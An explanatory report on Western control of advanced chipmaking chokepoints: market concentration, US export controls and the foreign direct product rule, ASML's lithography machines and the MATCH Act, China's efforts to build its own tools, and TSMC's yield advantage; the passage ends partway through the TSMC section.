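# Western control of advanced chipmaking, its chokepoints, and how photonic computing could change them

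## How advanced chips are made and what makes a supplier a chokepoint

An advanced computing chip is a small piece of silicon that carries billions of transistors, the switches a computer uses to do arithmetic. The chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems are among the hardest products to manufacture, and no country makes them alone. Typically an American company designs the chip, a Taiwanese company makes it with Dutch, American and Japanese machines, and South Korean memory goes in beside it. At several of these steps, no more than three companies in the world can do the work. Such a step is a chokepoint if buyers cannot do without it and would need years to replace it. A government with authority over the suppliers can then decide who gets to buy. The United States has used that power against China on a large scale since October 2022, and China holds comparable power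 over several metals that chipmakers need. Photonic computing, which carries or processes data as light instead of electrical signals, would change some of the steps and perhaps also who controls them.

### From a design file to a server

Most of the dispute concerns one kind of chip, the AI accelerator, which is designed for the large matrix multiplications that AI models require. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of these chips and has more than 85 percent of the AI chip market, according to Fishman's *How to Fight an Economic War* (2026). AMD is Nvidia's main competitor on the open market. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also design accelerators for their own services, as do Alibaba and Huawei in China.

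Engineers can't draw billions of transistors by hand, so they lay out, simulate and check the circuit with electronic design automation (EDA) software. The main suppliers are Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. In the database used in Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, the American share of this software is 96 percent. All of Lin's figures rest on industry data from around 2021. Designers also license ready-made blocks such as processor cores. American companies hold 52 percent of that market, and Arm, a British company with a Japanese owner, holds 43 percent.

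Nvidia owns no chip factory, so it sends the finished layout to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The foundry builds up the circuit layer by layer on a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon. For each layer, one machine deposits a thin film and another coats it with light-sensitive photoresist. A lithography machine then projects the circuit pattern onto the resist from a master copy, the photomask. Other machines etch the pattern into the film and clean away the residue, and the cycle repeats. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, cites OECD figures of more than a thousand process steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals.

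A handful of companies make the machines. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns. Its one rival in the most advanced type of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines is Japan's Nikon, which has 9 percent of that market. The supply of less well-known tools can be just as concentrated. Two Japanese firms, Screen and Tokyo Electron, make 96 percent of the machines that apply photoresist. Two American firms, Applied Materials and Lam Research, make 91 percent of plasma deposition tools and, on Lin's figures, all of the electrochemical coating tools. These machines are not interchangeable, so a factory that lacks one essential type cannot produce chips. The wafers and photoresists come largely from Japan, where Shin-Etsu and SUMCO are the major wafer makers.

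The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) does most of the fabrication. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) put its share of foundry revenue at 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, followed by Samsung with 5.9 percent, China's SMIC with 5.4, Taiwan's UMC with 3.9 and the American company GlobalFoundries with 3.2. Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* puts TSMC's share at 73 percent. Both estimates combine the newest chips with much older ones, in which UMC and GlobalFoundries specialise, so they understate TSMC's share of the most advanced chips.

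An accelerator also needs memory that can feed it data quickly. This high-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked vertically. Three companies make it: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Joining the stacks to the processor requires advanced packaging, another specialised step in which TSMC is again central, with a process called CoWoS. Japanese suppliers such as Ibiden make the substrates on which the package sits. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron then mount the packages on boards and build the servers. The buyers are mostly cloud companies, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google the largest. Marciniak notes that a shortage of switches or optical modules can delay a data centre even after its accelerators have arrived.

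"Western" is a loose word for this chain, and it describes political alignment rather than location. Most of the physical work happens in East Asia, and companies headquartered in Taiwan took more than three-quarters of all foundry revenue in that second quarter. GlobalFoundries was the only American company in TrendForce's top ten. Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, put the American share of the world's chipmaking capacity at 10 percent, and warned that designers such as Nvidia and AMD would be unable to produce their most advanced chips if a crisis cut them off from foreign foundries. Khan lists Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Germany as the countries that, with the United States, lead at nearly every step. All of them are American allies or partners. Washington can use their chokepoints only while they cooperate or American law can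 reach their firms, and it depends on them for its own supply.

### Four tests for a chokepoint

Many companies dominate a market without giving their government leverage over anyone. Four tests help distinguish a chokepoint from a supplier that is merely large: how concentrated the supply is, whether buyers have a substitute, how long a replacement would take to build, and which government has legal authority over the supplier.

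Concentration is the easiest to measure. The usual yardstick is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in a market:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

With shares in percent, a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. For the foundry market, TrendForce's five largest shares give

72.5² + 5.9² + 5.4² + 3.9² + 3.2² ≈ 5,346.

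Smaller firms hold the remaining 9.1 percent of the market and together add at most 28 points to the score. TSMC alone accounts for 98 percent of the total score of about 5,350, which is higher than the 5,000 that a market split equally between two firms would have.

For export controls, though, measuring concentration by firm can be misleading. Three design-software companies of equal size would score 3,333, which suggests some competition. By country, the American share of 96 percent gives a score of at least 9,216. A government order that cuts a Chinese customer off from one American supplier will usually cut it off from the other two on the same day.

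A market can score high on the index without giving its main supplier lasting leverage, as medical masks show. Fishman recalls that in January 2020 the United States imported roughly three-quarters of its masks from China, and American producers met less than a tenth of demand. China's share alone adds 5,625 points to the index, more than the total for the foundry market. When the COVID-19 outbreak led Beijing to curb exports, American shelves went empty. But masks are simple to make, so they were plentiful by the summer, and within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. The chip industry has similar cases. Japan has 88 percent of the market for wafer handlers, but Lin points out that these machines are relatively uncomplicated and that the United States, South Korea, Taiwan, France and China also make them.

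Substitutes for an advanced chip or machine are harder to judge, because a product can exist without being a usable replacement. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both brought products of the newest generation, 2 nm, to market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC. TSMC therefore nominally has two competitors at the frontier, but Counterpoint Research describes Samsung as still working on its 2 nm yield, the proportion of chips that come out usable. TrendForce reports that TSMC's 3 nm and 5/4 nm lines are fully booked. A customer who changes supplier also has to qualify the new process, and one who changes accelerator may have to rewrite software and retrain engineers. A second designer does not help much if it relies on the same foundry and memory as the first.

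How long a target takes to rebuild depends on what it has to rebuild. In January 2021 Khan described China as making small quantities of 14 nm chips, three generations and six years behind the 5 nm chips then at the frontier. Only 8 percent of Chinese chip subsidies went to machines and materials, against 65 percent to factories and 17 percent to designers, and Khan concluded that China would still need foreign tools even if the rest of its programme succeeded. By July 2022 SMIC, China's best foundry, had announced a 7 nm chip. That was much faster progress than the six-year gap suggested, but it took a lot of money and SMIC made the chip on imported machines. Replacing those machines is a separate and longer job.

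Fishman would add the condition that the side applying the pressure must suffer much less than the target. Canada is vulnerable to American tariffs because it sends more than 75 percent of its exports to the United States and cannot quickly sell them elsewhere. But a 25 percent tariff would also have cost American households about $700 each, by one economist's estimate, and the government exempted the great majority of Canadian goods. By December 2025 the effective rate was 3.1 percent.

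### Legal reach and the foreign direct product rule

The fourth test, legal reach, comes from the best-known theory of this kind of power, set out by Farrell and Newman (2019) in *Weaponised interdependence*. They argue that global networks tend to grow lopsided because new users join the hub that most others already use, which makes it more useful still, until rivals can no longer draw people away. Earlier theorists such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had expected several competing hubs and a gradual evening-out. Farrell and Newman argue that a state can turn the imbalance into a weapon if it has legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions through which it can give the hub orders. The state may then be able to watch what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

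In their two cases, SWIFT and the internet, the United States had different powers. SWIFT is a cooperative near Brussels whose messages tell banks where to send money, and by 2016 about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it. The United States and its European allies could both watch SWIFT's traffic and expel members, if they agreed. The United States hosted the internet's hub and could watch its traffic even without its allies' consent, but it could not cut another country off because it had no domestic institutions for ordering companies to do so.

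The chip industry fits this theory imperfectly. Farrell and Newman mention supply chains as a likely parallel without studying them, and the cause of concentration is different. Banks join SWIFT because other banks use it, whereas Khan attributes the small number of leading chip firms to rising costs, economies of scale and the clustering of know-how. This difference affects how long a chokepoint lasts. A rival payment network has to persuade thousands of banks to switch at about the same time, while a rival machine maker has to build a working machine and find a few customers. Doing so is enormously difficult, but a determined state can pay for it.

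The theory does explain why American officials have put so much effort into jurisdiction. Ordinary export law covers goods that leave the United States, which would leave out a chip that a Taiwanese company makes in Taiwan. One long-standing remedy goes by content: a foreign item falls under American rules if it contains more than a minimum amount of controlled American content. The foreign direct product rule goes by the method of production. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an item made abroad is subject to American export regulations in either of two situations:

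- the item is the "direct product" of specified technology or software;
- the item comes from a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is itself a direct product of such technology or software.

An item covered by the regulations may still be legal to sell. The seller must work out whether a licence is required, which depends on the item, its destination, its use and its user. Some transactions that require a licence qualify for an exception.

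A phone chip that Huawei designs in China and TSMC makes in Taiwan may contain no American parts, but TSMC's production line includes American machines. From May 2020, the Huawei version of the rule covered chips that Huawei designed and had made on such lines. That August, the United States extended it to chips that other companies had designed and Huawei wanted to buy. American companies' shares of the deposition tool market matter because a foundry can hardly run an advanced line without their machines. Nearly every advanced chip in the world is therefore within reach of a rule that Washington can write on its own.

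The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has since issued more versions of the foreign direct product rule. Its *Foreign Direct Product Rules Analysis Table* sorts them by the technology or plant used, the product made, and the destination or buyer. In February 2022 the bureau issued versions for Russia and Belarus. Later that year, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*, it applied the Huawei model to Chinese organisations that it linked to advanced computing and weapons of mass destruction. In December 2024 the bureau added versions for chipmaking equipment, along with new controls on high-bandwidth memory.

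One weakness of the rule is that it gives foreign manufacturers a reason to design American technology out of their products. *Rethinking Export Controls*, a 2024 study by Dallas, relays one analyst's report that even KLA, an American maker of inspection machines, had considered removing American technology from its own equipment. The rule also made Japanese and Dutch toolmakers that use little American technology more attractive to Chinese buyers. So Washington still needs allied governments to impose matching controls.

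The largest use of these powers so far came on October 7, 2022, when a US rule restricted sales to China of chips above set performance thresholds, items for supercomputers, and equipment for making advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes the rule as a response to national security concerns. Dallas summarises its purpose as keeping China from high-performance computing, which can train advanced AI models and serve work on hypersonic and nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, described a broader aim, saying the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible".

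### Dallas's objection, and three uses of leverage

A supplier can pass all four tests and still give its government less power than expected. Dallas argues that a chokepoint also works only if the supply chain is linear, so that blocking one step blocks everything after it, and if the target needs the final product to get what it wants. China wants 5 nm chips as a means to working telephone networks, AI models and weapons. If it can get those without such chips, the chokepoint is what Dallas calls a "mirage".

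Some ways around a chokepoint are more convincing than others. Huawei might redesign its 5G base stations to use 28 nm chips instead of 14 nm ones, with better software making up the difference. The chokepoint would then be a true mirage, since customers would get the same service without the more advanced chip. Dallas's other main example is a Chinese cloud company that trains its models in data centres outside China, where the rules of the time did not stop it from installing the most advanced accelerators. But that company still needs the accelerators, and the United States can close the legal gap with another rule, so the chokepoint is intact. Advanced chips seem much closer to necessary for training large AI models than for running base stations, though Dallas also suggests linking larger numbers of simpler chips, which would cost more and be less efficient.

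Dallas has firmer evidence on a related point, which is that equal market shares can produce unequal results. American firms dominated both the design software that Huawei used and the deposition machines that SMIC used, with around 90 percent of the market in each case, and the United States put both companies under similar controls at roughly similar times. Huawei's revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021. SMIC's quarterly revenue more than doubled, from 5.8 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2019 to 13 billion three years later. Dallas attributes much of the contrast to how each product reaches its user. A software supplier can end a short-term licence at once, whereas a machine already bolted to the floor of a Chinese factory goes on working, at least until it needs parts or service. SMIC also gained the custom of Chinese firms that could no longer buy abroad. (The worldwide chip shortage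 of those years helped foundries everywhere, so the controls cannot take all the credit for SMIC's growth.)

How much this matters depends on whether a government wants to use its leverage for denial, bargaining or deterrence. Denial means withholding a product to keep the target weaker than it would otherwise be, whatever the target then does. Bargaining means trading access for a change in policy, or threatening to remove access until the policy changes. Khan, for example, proposed offering China looser export controls in return for lower chip subsidies. Deterrence means keeping the threat in reserve to discourage a future act.

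These aims call for opposite policies, which Fishman illustrates with a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan. If the United States wants to deter an invasion, it should sell China as much technology as it can, so that China grows dependent and has more to fear from a cut-off. If it wants to make an invasion less likely to succeed, it should cut China off now, because economic attrition does little once a short war has begun. Within the Trump administration, Secretary of State Marco Rubio pushed for tighter controls, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted China "addicted" to American chips.

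Khan's 2021 plan tried to combine denial with leverage. The United States and its allies would refuse to sell China the machines for making advanced chips but keep selling it most of the chips themselves for peaceful commercial uses, so that China would stay dependent on a product they could later withhold. The October 2022 controls withheld the best chips as well as the machines. This denied China more but left less to threaten it with later, and it gave Chinese buyers who had been content with Nvidia a reason to pay for a domestic alternative.

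## ASML and the machines that print advanced chips

Lithography machines are the hardest to replace of all the machines that the United States and its allies withhold from China. ASML, in the Dutch town of Veldhoven, makes almost all of the advanced ones. In 2025 it sold 48 EUV systems and 279 of the older DUV systems and took in 32.7 billion euros, according to *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. No Chinese chipmaker has an EUV machine, and China's best chips are made on imported DUV machines. By December 2026 the US Congress was close to voting on whether ASML could keep selling and repairing those DUV machines.

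### From tin droplet to wafer

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). No lamp or ordinary laser gives off enough of it to print chips, so ASML's machine makes it from tin.

A generator shoots about 50,000 droplets of molten tin, each about 25 micrometres across, into a vacuum chamber every second. A carbon dioxide laser hits every droplet twice. The first pulse flattens the droplet into a disc to make a larger target for the second. The second pulse, which is much stronger, heats the disc to hundreds of thousands of degrees and turns it into plasma, a gas of charged particles that gives off EUV light. A curved mirror collects the light and directs it into the rest of the machine. Hydrogen flows through the chamber to keep the tin from coating the mirror.

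Glass and air both absorb EUV light, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses and sends the light through a vacuum. Each mirror is coated with dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick. The layers' faint reflections add up, but the mirror still reflects only about 70 percent of the light. One group of mirrors shapes the beam and directs it onto the mask, which is also a mirror, with the circuit pattern laid over it in a material that absorbs EUV. Six more mirrors shrink the reflected pattern to a quarter of its size and project it onto the wafer. The mask and the wafer move in step, so a narrow strip of light sweeps across one chip-sized field. Then the wafer shifts and the machine prints the next field.

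The light reflects about eleven times after it leaves the source, and each reflection preserves about 70% of it, so about 2% remains. A 250-watt source would deliver about 5 watts to the wafer, less whatever the pattern on the mask absorbs. The photoresist needs a fixed dose of light to react, so with a weaker source each exposure takes longer and the factory finishes fewer wafers an hour.

### What each machine can resolve

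A single formula governs how fine a pattern any of these machines can print:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

"Smallest feature" here means half the distance from one line to the next in a dense pattern. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. Fine detail on the mask scatters light at steep angles, so a wider cone captures more of that light. k₁ stands for everything else, such as the photoresist and the shape of the beam, and in a single exposure it can't fall below 0.25. For an immersion DUV machine, the most advanced kind of DUV, the limit is 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nm.

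| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Limit at k₁ = 0.25 | Resolution ASML states | k₁ this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 35.7 nm | 38 nm | 0.27 |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10.2 nm | 13 nm | 0.32 |
| High-aperture EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6.1 nm | 8 nm | 0.33 |

EUV light has a wavelength 14 times shorter than DUV light, but at the same k₁, EUV machines print features only about 3.5 times finer than immersion DUV machines because their numerical aperture is smaller. Immersion machines hold a film of water between the last lens and the wafer, which raises their aperture above 1, while the first EUV machines have an aperture of 0.33. ASML's newest EUV machines narrow this difference with larger mirrors. They shrink the pattern eightfold in one direction and fourfold in the other, so each exposure covers half the usual area.

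The names of chip generations don't correspond to these lengths. In TSMC's 7 nm process the tightest metal lines lie about 40 nm apart, which makes the smallest feature 20 nm in the formula's terms. An EUV machine can print that in one exposure and an immersion DUV machine can't. A chipmaker without EUV has to build the layer up through multipatterning, as SMIC does. (The channels that guide light on a photonic chip are hundreds of nanometres wide, so DUV machines can print them.)

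### Why ASML has no rival

EUV took so long to become a product that every company except ASML gave up on it. The research began largely in the United States, where from 1997 an Intel-led consortium paid national laboratories to develop the technique. The American government let ASML join but excluded Nikon and Canon, the leading Japanese makers. Nikon built its own prototype and later dropped it. According to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026), ASML shipped its first EUV tools in 2006, but commercial production with EUV began only in 2019. During those 13 years, ASML relied on its customers for money and testing. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought shares in the company and helped pay for its research, and they tested successive versions of the machine in their factories. A newcomer would need customers equally willing to test machines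 that don't yet work.

It would also need ASML's suppliers. Low and colleagues count 5,100 of them, and more than 100,000 components in each EUV machine. The mirrors, the laser and the light source are among the hardest parts to make, and ASML gets each from a single company.

Zeiss, in southern Germany, grinds and coats the mirrors. It has claimed that if a mirror were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be a tenth of a millimetre high. ASML owns almost a quarter of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the mirrors. Trumpf, near Stuttgart, builds the carbon dioxide laser. These two companies give Germany a direct stake in American rules about ASML, as Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) points out.

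The light source, where a laser strikes tin, comes from Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013. Cymer's location gives the US government several kinds of legal control over a machine that ASML assembles in Veldhoven. The source counts as American content under the export rules, and most Cymer employees are subject to American restrictions on what "US persons" may do for Chinese chipmakers. The Commerce Department could also, in principle, stop the source from leaving California, and without it ASML could not finish an EUV machine for any customer. The United States has never done this, and doing so would seriously harm its own interests, since Intel, Micron and TSMC all need new machines from ASML.

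### From the block of 2019 to a patchwork of rules

American law gave American officials less power in the first dispute than this list suggests. SMIC ordered an EUV machine in 2018, and the Dutch government at first granted a licence. American officials looked for a way to block the sale themselves. The content rule would have allowed this if American parts made up more than a quarter of the machine's value, but press reports in early 2020 put the share below that. So they lobbied the Dutch government instead, and it let the licence lapse in 2019. No EUV machine has entered China since.

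Chinese chipmakers turned to DUV. The October 2022 controls made that harder by barring American citizens and residents from supporting advanced chip factories in China without a licence, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers there. But most staff at ASML, Nikon and Tokyo Electron are not American, so the American government needed matching rules from the Netherlands and Japan. It reached an understanding with both in January 2023.

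Japan's rules took effect that July and require a licence for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, including some lithography machines. The Dutch rules followed in September and covered ASML's better immersion machines, from the NXT:2000i upwards. In October 2023 the United States extended its controls to the older NXT:1970i and 1980i, if they were going to an advanced Chinese factory, by lowering the permitted share of American content in such machines from a quarter to zero. A year later the Dutch government began requiring its own licence for the two models. When the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted shipments from the Netherlands and Japan, which already had their own controls.

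Each round blocked some models and some customers but left others open. According to Low and colleagues, China can still import a version of the 1980i under the Dutch rules. They estimate that it imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), Chinese manufacturers spent more than $13 billion on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and more than 300 are probably now running in Chinese factories. Rules that depend on the customer are also hard to enforce, because a factory that buys a machine for older chips can later use it for more advanced ones.

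### The MATCH Act

On April 2, 2026, Republicans and Democrats in both houses of Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, to replace this patchwork with one common ban. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* summarises the original terms: no DUV exports to any customer in China, restrictions on five Chinese companies named in the bill, and 150 days for allied governments to follow suit. Later that month the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a longer and more flexible version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). It contains these main terms:

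- **Equipment.** Officials have 90 days to list "key chokepoint" equipment, meaning machines and components that China and other countries of concern don't make in high volume and at comparable quality. No one could sell these to China without a licence, and the licensing office would presume refusal.
- **Factories.** For factories that make advanced chips, and for Chinese toolmakers, the presumption of refusal covers nearly all equipment. Servicing needs a licence too.
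- **Exceptions.** Existing factories in China that belong to foreign companies, such as Samsung's and TSMC's, may still buy.
- **Deadline.** Allied governments have 240 days to adopt controls with "the same practical effect". The Commerce Department can extend this once, by up to 60 days. After that it must impose American controls on the equipment of any ally that has not complied.
- **Expiry.** The act lapses after five years.

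The means of imposing those controls are much broader than what failed in 2019. A foreign machine with any controlled American content would fall under American rules. So would a machine containing a chip made with American tools or software, as almost all modern machines do. The department could also limit what ASML does with the American components it already buys. The text lists deep ultraviolet light sources among the parts for officials to examine, and Cymer makes those as well as EUV ones.

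The servicing clause matters at least as much as the sales ban, because machines already in Chinese factories keep working after sales stop, as Dallas noted of SMIC. The bill defines servicing to include repair, calibration, software updates, training, remote troubleshooting and even maintenance advice. Lithography machines are delicate and need constant adjustment, so a factory without ASML's engineers and spare parts would probably produce less, though how quickly its output would fall is uncertain. Critics in IO+'s account doubt that a freeze would stop China's progress, because its engineers could take apart, modify and copy the machines they have.

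The sponsors offer a security argument and a commercial one. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), committee chairman Brian Mast argued that China can't make its own chips without these tools and probably won't be able to for years. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) describes the bill as closing the gap between American and allied rules. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America's chip making leadership* reports that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wants a level playing field for toolmakers, since American firms now lose sales that foreign competitors are still allowed to make. He also told a Dutch newspaper that China would use ASML's machines to build an industry that eventually drives ASML out.

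The Dutch government objects mainly to the method. "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, also called the act unnecessary, given the existing rules. That complaint is weaker, because China has bought so many machines under those rules. But the objection to the method matters in practice, because Dutch licensing officers carried out the controls of 2019 and 2023, and the United States would still want their help in enforcing a ban that they resent.

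ASML has publicly opposed the act, as Boero reports in *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act et s'inquiète des restrictions* (2026). The investment research firm Morningstar estimates that the act threatens 5 to 7 billion euros of ASML's Chinese sales, or about 15 to 21 percent of its 2025 revenue, but that demand elsewhere is strong enough for the company to redirect most of the affected machines. If so, the lasting harm to ASML may come from China's response. IO+ expects China to further restrict raw material exports. It also notes that under decrees China issued in 2026, foreign companies risk severe punishment for dropping contracts because of another country's sanctions. ASML could then be unable to obey one government without breaking the other's law.

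The sponsors have tried to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On December 8, 2026, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that a Democratic senator thought the act was too broad and might have to wait. But that evening Bloomberg reported that the House's defence bill included the act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The Associated Press wrote on December 9 that a vote could come within days, and Sjoerdsma flew to Washington to lobby against the act. trend.at's *ASML besorgt über Verschärfung der US-Exportkontrollen* (2026) reported that ASML's shares fell by more than 3 percent that day.

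ASML's head of geopolitical affairs, Sebastian Reyn, told Dutch members of parliament that it remained to be seen whether the Trump administration would carry out the act if it passed, according to Nieuws.nl's *ASML en de Match Act* (2026). Under the committee's version, officials would decide which machines count as chokepoints and whether an ally's own controls have the same practical effect. That version would also give Chinese buyers most of a year to stockpile, a risk acknowledged in its text.

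### China's own machines

A ban on DUV sales would matter less if China could make the machines itself, and it began to do so in 2026. Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology had delivered its first five immersion DUV machines by July, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). Chipmakers are now testing whether the machines can print 28 nm chips accurately in continuous use, which a successful demonstration can't establish.

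The machines are a real advance, but there are very few of them. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts Chinese output at five machines a year against 130 for ASML. (The ASML figure presumably covers only immersion machines, since the company sold 279 DUV systems of all kinds in 2025.) At five a year, China would need 60 years to replace the roughly 300 imported machines already in its factories. Output will surely grow, but quality is a separate problem. Most layers of a 28 nm chip need only one exposure, whereas a 7 nm chip made on DUV machines needs several exposures for a single layer, and these have to line up to within a few nanometres. A machine that passes its tests at 28 nm may therefore still be too inaccurate to make AI chips.

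China's EUV effort is at an earlier stage. In late 2025, press reports said that a team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in Shenzhen early that year. The prototype produced EUV light but had made no chips by August 2026, when James reviewed the programme.

In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a separate EUV light source. The company claims that Chinese suppliers make 90 percent of the parts and promises a commercial version within three to five years. The prototype delivers 15 watts, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). ASML treated about 250 watts as the threshold for volume production, and its current sources deliver several hundred. An exposure that takes one second at 250 watts would take almost 17 seconds at 15 watts, so a factory could hardly make money with such a machine. The source also has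 to run for months with few interruptions, and a complete machine needs mirrors and a stage that moves the wafer with nanometre precision.

Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that South Korean experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University suggests that Beijing may want to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University points to pressure within China, where state-funded projects have to show results and a prototype attracts more money. Both motives are plausible and are a reason to trust delivered machines more than announcements, but they are not grounds for dismissing Aishengna's five machines.

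### How long the lead may last

The most careful public forecast, by Low, Turner and Dean, appeared in June 2026, a month before news of those deliveries. It puts large-scale commercial use of Chinese immersion DUV machines capable of 7 nm production in the mid-2030s, and of Chinese EUV machines that can make 5 nm chips or better in the late 2030s. A prototype that emits light, or even prints a few working chips, wouldn't meet either milestone.

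The method starts from a base rate, meaning how long similar projects took in the past. Only ASML has ever brought an EUV machine to market, so the base rate for EUV comes from its history alone. Nikon could be a second case for immersion DUV, but Low and colleagues leave it out because ASML now has 98.7 percent of the market (Nikon had 9 percent in Lin's older data). They then consider why China might be faster or slower than ASML was.

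Such reasoning leads to the late 2030s because ASML took 13 years to get from its first shipped EUV tools to commercial production, and 13 years from the Shenzhen prototype of 2025 is 2038. This rough estimate depends heavily on its starting point. ASML's 2006 tools went to research centres that used them to print test patterns, and if the Shenzhen machine is less advanced than those were, the date moves into the 2040s. A single case also doesn't show how widely such projects vary.

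China has some advantages that ASML lacked. It knows that EUV works and which of many possible designs succeeded, whereas ASML spent years on problems that might have had no solution. It has extensive state support, engineers who have worked at ASML, and hundreds of ASML's DUV machines to study. Its chipmakers have a strong reason to accept a mediocre domestic machine if they can't buy a good foreign one, and the MATCH Act would strengthen that reason. But ASML could buy the world's best mirrors and lasers, while China has to develop its own equivalents of Zeiss, Trumpf and Cymer at the same time as its own equivalent of ASML.

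Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects faster progress. In March 2026 he predicted that by 2030 China would have DUV tools made entirely at home and "pre-commercial" EUV tools. His EUV prediction may not conflict with the forecast. Low and colleagues point out that ASML's tools were pre-commercial, in some sense, from 2006 to 2019, so a Chinese machine could reach that stage in 2030 and still be many years from use on a production line. The two forecasts differ more on DUV, by perhaps five years, although tools made entirely in China wouldn't necessarily be good enough for 7 nm chips or available in quantity. Aishengna's deliveries make Patel's date seem more achievable than it did in March.

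AI is the best reason to doubt a base rate from before 2019, because engineers then did all this work without it. AI systems can now help design optics, simulate plasma and write control software, which are much of what makes lithography difficult. But people still have to polish the mirrors, run the source for months to see what wears out, and print thousands of test wafers. If half of ASML's 13 years went on design and analysis, and AI made that part five times faster, the total would fall to 6.5 + 1.3 = 7.8 years, and the date would move from 2038 to about 2033. Even faster AI would save at most another 1.3 years, because the physical work would still take 6.5. ASML can use the same AI to improve its own machines, so an earlier Chinese EUV machine would not necessarily narrow the gap.

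If the MATCH Act became law in December 2026 on the committee's terms, it would expire at the end of 2031. By Low and colleagues' forecast, China would still be several years from replacing ASML's DUV machines at that point, and Congress would have to renew the act to keep its restrictions in force. If Patel is right, the act's ban on DUV sales would lose much of its effect before it expired.

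## TSMC and the concentration of chip fabrication in Taiwan

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips on machines that its rivals can also buy. Samsung and Intel both have EUV machines from ASML, and Intel was the first chipmaker to install the newest high-aperture model. TSMC does not plan to adopt that model until 2030, according to 张's account of the company's October 2026 earnings call, *台积电法说会*. When an analyst suggested that TSMC was falling behind, its chairman, C.C. Wei, replied that a later start was no disadvantage. The results so far support him. TSMC leads because it gets more working chips out of its machines, and most of the factories where it does this are in Taiwan.

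### Why the same machines give different results

Even if every process step succeeded 99.9 percent of the time, only 37 percent of chips would survive the first thousand steps. Raising the success rate of each step to 99.99 percent would increase that to 90 percent. ASML and the other toolmakers supply the machines, but the chipmaker has to choose the temperatures, gases and timings, and work out which step is ruining its chips. TSMC has built up this knowledge over decades and keeps it secret.

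The simplest model of yield, the share of chips that work, assumes that defects land on the wafer at random. A chip of area A then has A × D defects on average, where D is the number of defects per square centimetre, and the chance that it has none is

yield = e^(−A × D)

Area matters a great deal because it is in the exponent. A phone processor might measure 1 cm² and a large accelerator 8 cm², which is nearly the most that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. About 640 of the phone chips or 64 of the accelerators fit on a standard 300 mm wafer. If a processed wafer costs $20,000, which is roughly the price that press reports give for 3 nm, the formula gives these results:

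| Chip | Defects per cm² | Yield | Working chips per wafer | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor, 1 cm² | 0.1 | 90% | 579 | $35 |
| Phone processor, 1 cm² | 0.3 | 74% | 474 | $42 |
| Accelerator, 8 cm² | 0.1 | 45% | 29 | $700 |
| Accelerator, 8 cm² | 0.3 | 9% | 6 | $3,400 |

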